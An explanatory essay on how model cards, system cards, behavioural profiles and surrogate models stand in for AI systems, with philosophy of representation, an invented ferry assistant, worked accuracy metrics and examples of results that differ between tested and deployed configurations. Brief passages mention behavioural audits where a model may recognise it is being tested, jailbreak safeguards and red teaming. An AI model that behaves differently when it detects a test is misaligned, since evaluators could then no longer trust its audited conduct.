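# Whether simulations, behavioural profiles and model cards can stand in for AI systems

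## What it takes to stand in for an AI system

An AI system is software built around a trained neural network, together with the instructions, tools, settings and safeguards with which people use it. Buyers, regulators, researchers and often the system's own developer need to know how it behaves, but they do not always examine the system itself. Running it thousands of times may cost too much, its owner may not grant access, or the version in question may not be finished. They may instead examine a document about the system, a summary of its recorded answers, a cheaper model that imitates it, or a simulation of its future use. A stand-in is anything people examine in place of an AI system to draw conclusions about it, and the target is the system they want to learn about.

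Older sciences also rely on stand-ins. Engineers tow scale models of hulls through tanks, and doctors study X-ray images of ankles. Philosophers of science have long asked what makes such an object represent one thing rather than another, and much of their work applies to AI. But it requires the thing represented to be clearly defined, and an AI system is less clearly defined than an ankle.

### The parts of one assistant

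Tern is an invented assistant that answers customers' questions on a ferry company's website. Its central part is the model, a trained network defined completely by its numerical weights. Developers save the weights repeatedly during training, and each saved version is a snapshot. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, gives it tools and manages its memory. The table lists Tern's parts and one possible change to each.

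| Part | In Tern | A possible change | What a customer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The version that the developer saved in March | The company moves to the May version | Shorter answers, with fewer questions back |
| Instructions | A text that the company places before every conversation | One new line: offer a voucher first | A voucher offer where Tern used to offer a refund |
| Tools | A lookup in the booking database | The company disconnects the lookup | Requests for details that Tern used to find, or a wrong sailing time |
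| Harness | Software that passes the last 20 messages to the model | It passes only the last 5 | Tern recommends a boat without a lift to someone who mentioned a wheelchair early on |
| Sampling settings | A low "temperature" | A higher one | Different answers to the same question |
| Safeguards | A filter that blocks payment card numbers | A filter that blocks any long number | A refusal for someone who pastes in a booking number |

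A language model generates text by sampling. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Temperature adjusts the draw without changing the model's weights. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that Tern's answer to a refund request can open with "Yes" (probability 0.6), "Please" (0.3) or "Unfortunately" (0.1). At temperature 1, these probabilities stay the same. At temperature 0.5, the software squares them and rescales, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 2, it takes their square roots and rescales, which raises the probability of "Unfortunately" to about 0.19.

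With two options for each of the six parts, the company could assemble 64 systems, 32 of them around the same snapshot. The parts also interact. An instruction to quote the customer's booking is useful while the lookup is running, but it can lead the model to invent bookings once someone disconnects the lookup. A claim such as "the model offers refunds" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model's instructions, tools and settings.

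Several things could stand in for Tern. A model card is a developer's description of a model, and a system card also covers the model's safeguards and test results. A behavioural profile summarises, in words or scores, how a system behaves, based on its recorded responses. A surrogate is a model that people use in place of the target because it costs less to run or is easier to inspect. It may be a second network trained to imitate the target, or a formula with a few adjustable numbers that predicts the target's choices. Where nobody can test the target, people may have to rely on results for a related model, such as its predecessor. In a simulated deployment, a developer replays past conversations through a new version before releasing it. Even a test of Tern is a test of a stand-in if the testers' configuration differs from the one customers use.

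### When something represents one particular system

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016, last revised May 2026) separates what makes one thing a representation of another from what makes a representation accurate. A theory of the first has to allow for mistakes, because an inaccurate picture of an object is still a picture of that object. It also has to explain why a photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing when the wing does not represent the photograph. The entry traces this point about direction to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who held that the core of representation is denotation, the relation in which a symbol stands for a thing, as a name does for its bearer.

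Denotation requires very little. In *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation* (2006), Callender and Cohen argue that a salt shaker on a dinner table can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. They think scientific representations work the same way. A drawing represents a bridge because its maker intends it to, and the power to represent ultimately comes from the minds of makers and users. The obvious objection is that nobody can learn anything about Madagascar from a salt shaker. Callender and Cohen reply that this makes the shaker a useless representation, and that usefulness is a separate, practical matter. An upturned right hand is a useful map of Michigan because it has roughly the right shape, but the shape does not make it a map of Michigan. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this reply incomplete, since even a practical matter needs an explanation,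 and an explanation of how people learn from representations is most of what a scientist wants.

The thin notion is still useful for AI systems because it implies that a card belongs to a model because a developer issued it for that model, whatever the quality of its contents. Goodman also distinguished a picture of a certain kind from a picture of a particular thing. A painting of a unicorn is a unicorn-picture, but it is not a picture *of* any unicorn, because there are none. Similarly, a page of prose about a polite, careful, slightly wordy assistant is an assistant-description. Whether it describes Tern depends on whether somebody made it, or uses it, as a description of Tern, not on whether the adjectives fit.

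The salt shaker does not support what Chris Swoyer called surrogative reasoning, which is working on one object in order to reach conclusions about another. *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991) argues that this works because the representation and its target share a structure, so relations among the parts of one carry over to the other. But very different things can share a structure. A pendulum and a certain kind of electric circuit obey the same mathematics, so the shared structure cannot by itself determine which of them an equation is about. And if representation requires an exact match of structure, an inaccurate model does not represent its target at all. Defenders of the structural view can answer by adding a user who proposes the match as a hypothesis about one chosen target. That repairs the theory, but the user now picks the target, and the match determines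 only whether the hypothesis is true.

The same difficulty arises with AI systems that resemble one another. A profile may fit Tern well and three competing assistants just as well. It would then have high faithfulness, because conclusions drawn from it would closely match what Tern does, but no specificity, because it could not be used to tell Tern apart from other systems.

In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, Suárez set two necessary conditions for representation, neither of which relies on any one relation such as shared structure. First, people's use of a source must direct a competent and informed user to the target. Second, the source must allow such a user to draw specific inferences about the target that an arbitrary sign would not support. In his example, if a sheet of paper on a desk represents the sea and two pens represent ships, a user can infer that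 the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide. One could just as easily stipulate that the pens represent the sea and the paper represents the ships, but that would not support the same inferences.

In *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, Contessa objected that Suárez does not explain how a user can draw inferences from a representation. Suárez's defence is that representation has no deeper nature for a theory to uncover, much as some philosophers hold about truth, and that what makes the inferences possible varies from case to case. Contessa proposes that the user interprets the source in terms of the target, for example by taking a line on a map to stand for a particular railway line. Contessa's demand for an explanation seems right for stand-ins, because a score of 7 for "caution" in a profile of Tern supports no inference until a reader knows which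 behaviour earns a 7.

Contessa also orders the notions with examples from the London Underground. The Underground's logo denotes the network, but no passenger can plan a journey with it. A passenger can reason about the network from a 1930s map, but some of her conclusions will now be false. For example, she would conclude that no direct train links Euston and Oxford Circus, although the Victoria line now does. The conclusions she would draw from the current map are all true. Faithfulness therefore comes in degrees, but a thing must represent the network to misrepresent it. A passenger can still use the old map if she knows not to infer from a missing line that there is no train.

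Similarity fails as a theory of what makes something a representation, although it is the most intuitive answer. Goodman pointed out that if one thing resembles another, the second also resembles the first, and that everything resembles itself. Neither is true of representation in general. Any two things are also alike in some respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that crawls across the sand and happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill, without having drawn him or anyone else.

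Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, accepted most of this and argued that a model represents something because a scientist uses it to do so. He proposed a relation among four things: "S uses X to represent W for purposes P." The scientist picks out certain features of the model and claims that they are similar, to some degree, to features of the target. James Watson built his model of DNA from tin and cardboard and claimed that it resembled DNA in structure, but not in material. Critics answer that if the scientist's intention makes X a representation of W, similarity plays no part in making it one. They are right, but we lose little by accepting this, because similarity remains a good standard of accuracy.

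Similarity must be defined more exactly to serve as such a standard. Michael Weisberg adopted a method from psychology that weights each feature, counting shared features towards a match and features that only one side has against it. Wendy Parker pointed out that the method suits identical features better than close ones, such as two slightly different shades of red. Donal Khosrowi therefore suggested that "sharing a feature" should sometimes mean having values that are close enough. Nearly every comparison of AI systems needs this looser sense. If Tern declines 12% of refund requests and a surrogate declines 13%, their refusal rates differ, but the difference would not matter for most purposes.

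### Adequacy for purpose

Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, names accurate and comprehensive representation, relevant similarity and fitness for purpose as different conceptions of quality, and notes that the choice among them affects whether an evaluator must look beyond the relation between a representation and its target. An evaluator who judges by fitness for purpose must also consider whether this person, using this stand-in by this method and in these circumstances, is likely to reach this goal. A detailed technical report may be accurate but inadequate for a manager who cannot interpret it. A surrogate may do well on typed questions but badly once the company connects Tern to a telephone line. One good outcome doesn't establish much either. If the ferry company reads a model card, launches Tern and has a quiet summer, the card was adequate on that occasion, but a company with many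 decisions to make wants a stand-in that would lead to the right decision nearly every time.

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extended this standard to data, which they regard as representations. That includes the recorded responses from which people build behavioural profiles. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to object that the standard can stop being a good tool of evaluation when one group generates the data and another uses them. AI developers and their customers are often in this position. The developer who tested Tern's model in March did not know that a ferry company would let it pay out refunds. A defender of the standard could reply that the developer should record what the model did and in which configuration, and the company should judge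 whether that record answers its own question. How well this works depends on how detailed the record is, and a single average score would not help the company much.

The standard may also be too demanding, because for many goals nobody can establish that a stand-in is adequate. It is often sensible to choose a less ambitious goal. A profile that cannot predict how often Tern will promise a refund in error may still show that Tern sometimes does so, and that may be reason enough for the company to keep a member of staff in charge of payments.

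### Three questions about a stand-in

A stand-in raises three separate questions: whether it is about this system, whether it is accurate, and whether it can replace the system for a given decision. Callender and Cohen complained that philosophers conflate questions of the first two kinds. People discussing AI tend to conflate the last two, as if a sufficiently accurate stand-in were suitable for every use.

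Suppose that Tern's system card contains the sentence "Tern never promises a refund before checking the booking", and that Tern makes such promises in 4 conversations out of 100. The sentence is false, but the card still represents Tern. Callender and Cohen make the point with Paul Revere's lanterns, one if the British came by land and two if by sea. If his friend had hung one lantern while the British came by sea, the signal would still have represented the British approach, but wrongly. A false card is worth complaining about because it still represents Tern. If errors broke the connection between card and system, the company could answer any complaint by saying that the card described something else.

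A reader can also apply an accurate card to the wrong system. For example, every sentence in a card might be true of the system built on the March snapshot, but a reader might apply it to the system running in June, after the company has moved to the May snapshot. Suárez calls this mistargeting and distinguishes it from inaccuracy. Correcting the card fixes an inaccuracy, but avoiding mistargeting requires a date and version number on the card and a reader who checks them.

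A profile can also accurately describe a system it isn't about. One written for a hotel's assistant might match Tern's behaviour line by line, just as an ant's trail in the sand might happen to look like Churchill. The ferry company could adopt that profile, which would then represent Tern. But nobody revises the hotel's profile when Tern changes, so a match today gives little reason to expect one next month.

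The same stand-in can replace an AI system for one purpose but not for another. Suppose the company wants to compare two sets of instructions for Tern, A and B, and tries them on a cheap surrogate. The surrogate puts Tern's refusal rate at 22% under A and 30% under B, but the true rates are 12% and 20%. Both estimates are ten percentage points too high, yet they correctly show that A leads to fewer refusals. If the company has a rule that no assistant may refuse more than 15% of requests, however, the surrogate leads it to reject A, even though A meets the limit.

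An accurate model card may also be of no use for a particular decision. The model's ability to handle twelve languages is a fact about the snapshot, and it may settle whether the company should offer help in Danish. But whether Tern should pay out refunds unsupervised depends on the instructions, the lookup and the filter, none of which the model's developer chose.

### Two measures of accuracy

When researchers put a number on the match between a stand-in and its target, two measures come up again and again. Total-variation distance compares two distributions of answers. For each possible answer one takes the difference between the two probabilities, ignoring its sign, then adds up the differences and halves the sum:

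TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(answer) − q(answer)|

Suppose that Tern responds to a cancelled crossing with a refund in 60% of cases, a voucher in 30% and a transfer to staff in 10%, while a surrogate's figures are 50%, 30% and 20%. The differences are 0.10, 0 and 0.10, so the distance is 0.10, which means that 10% of the surrogate's answers would have to change to match Tern's distribution. The scale runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. A surrogate at 0.10 from Tern may also be at 0.10 from the hotel's assistant, in which case it is equally faithful to both systems and does not distinguish between them.

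Small distances can mislead in several ways. If Tern always grants refunds for cancellations and never for missed boats, and a surrogate does the reverse, each grants half the requests when the two cases are equally common. The distance is then 0 for the pooled answers but 1 for either case alone. An answer that Tern gives once in a thousand conversations and the surrogate never gives adds at most 0.001 to the distance, even if that answer leads to a court case. Chance, however, inflates the distance. Two batches of ten answers from Tern itself could easily split 6–3–1 and 5–3–2, which also gives 0.10, so careful researchers compare the target with itself before attributing a difference to the surrogate.

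The other measure, r², is the square of the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line. The invented scores below show the percentage of correct answers a profile predicts for Tern on each of five topics, and the percentage Tern achieves.

| Topic | Predicted from the profile | Tern's actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 50 | 60 |
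| Timetables | 60 | 80 |
| Luggage | 70 | 90 |
| Pets | 80 | 80 |
| Access | 90 | 90 |

The calculation of r² uses each score's deviation from its column's average. The products of the paired deviations add up to 600, the squared deviations in the prediction column add up to 1,000, and those in Tern's column add up to 600, so r² = 600² / (1,000 × 600) = 0.6. This is usually taken to mean that the best straight line through the five points accounts for 60% of the variation in Tern's scores.

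That best line may differ from the line on which prediction equals result. If every prediction were exactly 20 points too low, r² would still be 1. It would also be 1 if every prediction were 100 minus the actual score, which would rank Tern's best topics as its worst. Some researchers therefore use a stricter measure, often written R², which is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors of the raw predictions divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the actual scores from their average. For the five topics, the squared errors add up to 900 and the squared deviations to 600, so R² is 1 − 900/600, or −0.5. The negative value means that guessing Tern's average of 80 for every topic would have done better than the profile. The r² for the same data is 0.6, and since authors do not always distinguish the two symbols, a reader has to check which formula produced a published figure.

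## What model cards and system cards describe

The ferry company would probably learn about the model inside Tern from a document that the model's developer wrote. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed a standard form for such documents in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They pointed out that makers of electronic parts publish datasheets on how a component performs under different test conditions, while developers released machine learning models with very little similar documentation. Users were therefore left to discover the faults. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that computer vision systems made more errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women.

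### Nine fields on two pages

Mitchell and colleagues wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page record. They wrote these records for two models, one of which detects smiles in photographs.

| Field | What the developer records | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Version 1, from 2018, a neural network of a kind common in image recognition |
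| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Cartoon smiles and descriptions for blind people, but not the detection of emotions |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Age and gender, with skin type, camera and lighting as relevant but untested |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
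| Evaluation data | The test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | The test portion of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same, as far as the developer can disclose it | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by age, by gender and by both |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, precautions | The faces belong to public figures |
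| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the tests and further advice | No data on skin type, and only two gender categories |

The quantitative analyses were the most important part of the proposal, because an average can hide a failure. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white, and only a count by race and gender together would have revealed the problem. Similarly, the smile detector was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other groups that way. Its makers suggested that it might suit an application that picks out "fun moments" in photographs, but perhaps not one with a diverse public. The card contains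 enough detail for readers to judge for themselves whether the detector is adequate for a given purpose.

Mitchell and colleagues' other example is a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Applying version 1's results to version 5 would be a mistake that Suárez calls mistargeting, so Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to update the card with every release.

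"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that the form is so flexible that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". A developer may leave out proprietary training techniques and describe confidential training data only in outline. According to the paper, cards are unlikely to be standardised well enough to prevent misleading ones any time soon, so it recommends third-party audits as well.

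### From a record to a case for release

A smile detector has one task, but a large language model can write software, summarise contracts and operate a computer, so its developer cannot list or test all its uses. As models became more general, developers began to publish longer documents called system cards. OpenAI issued one with GPT-4 in March 2023. By November 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 ran to about 150 pages, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.5*. His later review, *Claude Opus 4.8*, gave the length of that model's card as 244 pages.

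The purpose of the cards changed along with their length. Mitchell and colleagues expected a developer to weigh a model's benefits and risks, decide to release it, and then attach the card. A system card includes much of that weighing. Anthropic's cards report whether a model has reached capability levels that the company defined in advance in its Responsible Scaling Policy, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and which safeguards the company has adopted as a result. A system card therefore contains both a description of the model and an argument about its risks, written by a developer with an interest in the conclusion.

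One card may also cover more than one AI system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company released in two forms. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic offers it for general use. A sentence about what "the model" can do is true of both, but they will answer some requests differently.

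### How a developer makes a card

Most of the results in a system card come from the developer's own staff, who begin testing before the model is finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the versions tested for dangerous capabilities during training, which include several snapshots with broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidate. A helpful-only model has had little or no training in refusing harmful requests, so testers can measure what it can do when it does not decline. These tests help a developer see how abilities develop, but a score from an early snapshot describes a network that customers will never use, so readers need to know which snapshot produced each score.

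Outsiders run some of the tests. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic names Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, among the evaluators who examined the model before release. These evaluators check particular findings but much less than the whole card, and the card's executive summary gives their results in Anthropic's words.

The developer also corrects the text, so a card's date matters even when the model has not changed. Soon after releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic amended its *System Card* (2025) on the subject of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It had written that it trained the model only on the public training puzzles, but it had also used the public test puzzles. Because a model may do well on puzzles it has practised, the change in training data affects how the scores should be read. The company replaced a chart of scores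 on the public test set with scores that the ARC Foundation had reported on a less accessible set, which Anthropic had not trained on. Most corrections to the Opus 4.6 card were smaller, such as lowering one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. But Anthropic also changed a promise about "all future models" above a certain capability to one about "all future frontier models", to match the wording in an earlier card.

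### The systems behind the Opus 5.5 results

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results from several objects. The table lists some of them and what a customer could conclude from each.

| Result | What Anthropic tested | What it implies for the product |
|---|---|---|
| It refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared | The model as an agent, without the additional safeguards of the released product | The product may stop more of them, but only a test with the safeguards can establish how many |
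| It ran a simulated influence campaign better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 | A helpful-only variant with reduced safety training | A rough upper limit on ability, with no estimate of how often the product would agree to help |
| It equalled or beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every reported cybersecurity test | Opus 5.5 | Little for most customers, because the product passes most such tasks to an older model |
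| Its cyber safeguards are about as robust as those of Fable 5.1 | The safeguards that Anthropic built for release | The finding carries over for as long as Anthropic leaves the safeguards unchanged |

In the first row, an agent is a model that acts through tools instead of only replying. Anthropic ran these tests in Claude Code, its programming tool, and in settings where the model operates a computer. The tests left out the production safeguards, which makes sense if the aim is to measure what the model's own training achieves, but it means the poor result alone doesn't describe the product. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has added a classifier, a separate program that screens a coding agent's actions before they take effect.

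Testing the classifier separately would not fill the gap. Suppose, in a hypothetical test, that the model complies with 20 of 100 malicious requests and the classifier misses 10 of the same 100. Harm requires both to fail on the same request. If their failures are independent, this happens in 2 cases, since 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. But a cleverly disguised request may get past both, and if all 10 of the classifier's failures are among the model's 20, it happens in 10 cases. The separate results are compatible with any number from 0, if the failures never overlap, to 10, so the developer has to test the model and classifier together to find the actual number.

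Findings that a model is unable to do something carry over to the product more easily. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 can assist with known chemical or biological weapons but does not reach its threshold for novel ones, because the model shares several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. A safeguard that only blocks answers cannot give the model a new ability, so if the model fails at a task without safeguards, the product should fail too, provided that the testers tried hard enough and gave the model tools as good as those a user could supply. Testers use helpful-only variants because a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for an inability. However, these variants have different weights, and the change in training that removes refusals may also slightly alter the model's abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers both a helpful-only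 and a fully trained version in its influence test, which gives readers an idea of how much the safety training held back.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case in which test results describe one model but the product uses another. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. A security company that chose Opus 5.5 for its cyber scores would mostly get answers from Opus 4.8, unless Anthropic admitted the company to a programme for verified professionals. The scores are still relevant to a regulator who wants to know what an attacker could do with Opus 5.5 after getting round the safeguards.

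Ordinary customers may care more about excessive caution. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests in its standard tests. It also says it has temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) while it works to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. The classifiers may therefore block customers' harmless questions more often than the model's own refusal rate suggests.

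Even a fix described in a model card may apply to only one product. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the instructions it gives the model on claude.ai, its own chat service. The ferry company writes its own instructions for Tern, so Tern would not get that fix if it were built on the same model.

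Anthropic relies heavily on an automated behavioural audit for its claims about a model's character, as opposed to its ability. The audit puts the model through simulated situations. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that there were roughly 2,000 scenarios and that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Such a comparison supports a ranking of models under the audit's conditions. Estimating the rate of misconduct in real use would also require knowing how closely the scenarios resemble that use and whether the model recognised them as tests.

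### Google's two documents for one model

Google divides the same work between a short card and a long report. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025), the card is meant to give essential information, including known limitations and safety performance. Google DeepMind publishes the full results of its safety evaluations in separate reports. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, as "rolling out soon". Mowshowitz, in a review also called *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 14 pages in the model's card and 217 in its report. Google's index of *Model cards* lists the card as last updated on 13 October, the day Dragan and Popa (2026) published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a post on the company's approach to safety.

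The short card keeps the outline of the 2019 proposal, with entries for training data, intended uses, limitations and evaluation, but is much less specific. Mowshowitz summarises the limitations as those of frontier models in general, such as hallucinations (confident false statements), along with occasional slowdowns and timeouts. This description would be equally accurate for Argon's competitors. The warning that the smile detector should not judge emotions was more useful because it addressed a tempting misuse of a particular model.

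One chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses what the model could contribute to misuse, with sections on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Each of these sections has a separate heading for external testing. Another chapter assesses the safeguards, including how well they resist jailbreaks. This layout makes it easier to tell findings about the model from findings about its safeguards, although readers still have to work out how the two combine.

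Google has disclosed more since the spring of 2025. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company said that the next detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, so people could use the preview before they could read the report. Some of its cards are still incomplete on their own. The card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, from Google DeepMind, refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for information on data processing, hardware and software.

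### How complete and accurate cards are

Many developers outside the largest companies never filled in the form that Mitchell and colleagues designed. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared public model cards with the proposal and found a substantial gap. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers were most likely to complete the section on training. They most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, though users need the last two to decide whether a model is fit for a purpose.

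In an experiment, the same researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and observed a moderate increase in downloads. This gives developers a commercial reason to write cards, but it doesn't show that readers made better choices, because a flattering card might also have attracted downloads.

The best-known measure for large companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to changes in some of the indicators and the addition of new companies. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. A longer system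 card does little to raise a company's score if the extra pages cover only safety tests.

These studies measure how complete the cards are, which anyone can assess by reading them. Accuracy is harder to assess because reproducing a figure requires the same model snapshot, test harness and settings, and often test questions that the developer keeps private. A different result might come from an error in the card or only from a difference in the setup. Anthropic's published corrections show that cards have contained errors, including one about training data that could change how a reader interprets a score. The number of remaining errors is unknown, because the corrections cover only those that somebody noticed and the company accepted.

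### What developers leave out

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might leave things out to protect trade secrets or comply with confidentiality agreements. Competitors may also copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk, a threat Anthropic considers serious enough that it built a safeguard against it into Opus 5.5. Publishing the questions from a weapons test could help someone trying to build a weapon, and it would spoil the test because later models might be trained on them. A short card is also useful to a small business that has nobody to read 217 pages.

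Mowshowitz, a persistent reader of these documents, partly agrees. He complained that in the Gemini 3 Pro card Google described tests and said it had learned a lot from them, but withheld the results. He found that Anthropic had done the same several times in its 150 pages. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's shorter card "stingy" by comparison. In the Argon documents, Google compares the new model sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz believes it picked whichever made Argon the winner, most clearly in the results on sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them). Google also reports in the card that the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model, "satisfied required launch thresholds".

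The argument for secrecy does not apply to the last two examples. A developer can keep its test questions private and still compare a model with the same predecessor throughout, or publish the threshold alongside the result. Without the threshold, a reader learns that Google was satisfied but not how the model performed.

### The European Union's documentation form

European law addresses part of this conflict by having developers disclose more to authorities than to the public. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, but exempts many open-source models. The Model Documentation Form is a template for this documentation. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

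The form asks for the following:

- the provider's name, the model's name and release date, evidence by which others can verify the model's authenticity, and any earlier model that the provider modified to make it
- the model's architecture and size, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- distribution channels and licences
- permitted and intended uses, and what a business needs in order to build the model into a product
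- the main steps and design choices in training
- the type, origin and amount of the data, how the provider obtained and filtered it, and how it looked for harmful material and bias
- the computing power and energy that training required

The form marks each entry with its intended recipients. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the information meant for them, while businesses that build on the model are entitled to a smaller selection. Most of the form covers how the provider made the model. Another chapter of the code requires providers of the most capable models to send the AI Office a separate report on risks, tests and safeguards.

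Companies that sign the code commit to keeping the form up to date and saving old versions for ten years after the model's release. In a dispute over Tern, an authority could then find out what the developer had documented about the March snapshot, even after the ferry company moved to the May one. The ferry company could ask which uses the developer permits and how to connect the model to its booking system, but it would still have to test for itself how Tern handles refunds.

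Under the same article, the public instead receives a summary of the content used for training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a version number and a date, names the exact model and refers readers to the system card.

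## When the system tested is not the system in use

Like developers' own model cards, public leaderboards and independent evaluations can report results for one configuration while customers use another. The configurations may differ in snapshot, harness or safeguards.

### A different version

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with published weights, and reported a score that put it second on LMArena. On this website, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The announcement noted that the score came from an "experimental chat version". LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. The Maverick that anyone could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

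OpenAI's o3 model changed between an early test and its release. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested a preview of o3. The preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the foundation's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that this was a different, smaller model, tuned for chat and product use.

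The preview's score is still good evidence of what OpenAI could build at the end of 2024, which might be what a forecaster wants to know. A company choosing a model in April 2025 needed the lower figure. The votes for the experimental Maverick are harder to use, because they reflect the appeal of a version that customers could not get.

### A different harness

A change of harness can matter just as much when the weights stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long game the software has to drop or condense part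 of the record. A model that no longer has a record of its early moves may repeat experiments that have already failed.

OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing Astra with other models. A comparison between models needs a common harness, since otherwise a better score might come from better software. But a common harness may lower the score of a model whose developer built it to work with different software, and a customer who uses OpenAI's features would learn more from the higher figure. Both scores measure the model together with a harness, because a model cannot play a game without software to pass it the screen and carry out its moves. If the ferry company put Astra into a harness that passes on only the last five messages, it would learn little about Tern from either score.

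### Safeguards around the same model

Like their 5.1 successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are one model, with extra safeguards on Fable. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the difficulties these safeguards caused for independent evaluators. Classifiers screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. If they flagged a prompt, Fable 5 never received it, and the user got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, the switch appeared in a separate log entry but not in the answer itself. An evaluator who collected only the answers would have credited some of Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

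The result may also depend on how the evaluator connects to the model. According to an Anthropic help page, the switch is automatic in the company's apps, but customers who use its API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) have to set up a fallback themselves. Two evaluators could therefore put the same questions to "Fable 5" and test different systems.

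A change in the safeguards can lower a score considerably. *Fable 5 is back* reports results from Mercor's own benchmarks after Anthropic re-released the model with a new cybersecurity classifier. Fable 5 solved 54.8% of the software engineering tasks in APEX-SWE, roughly 10 percentage points less than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, which flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and sent the blocked prompts to Opus 4.8. Results on professional-services tasks hardly changed, which supports this explanation, since a general decline in the model would probably have lowered them too.

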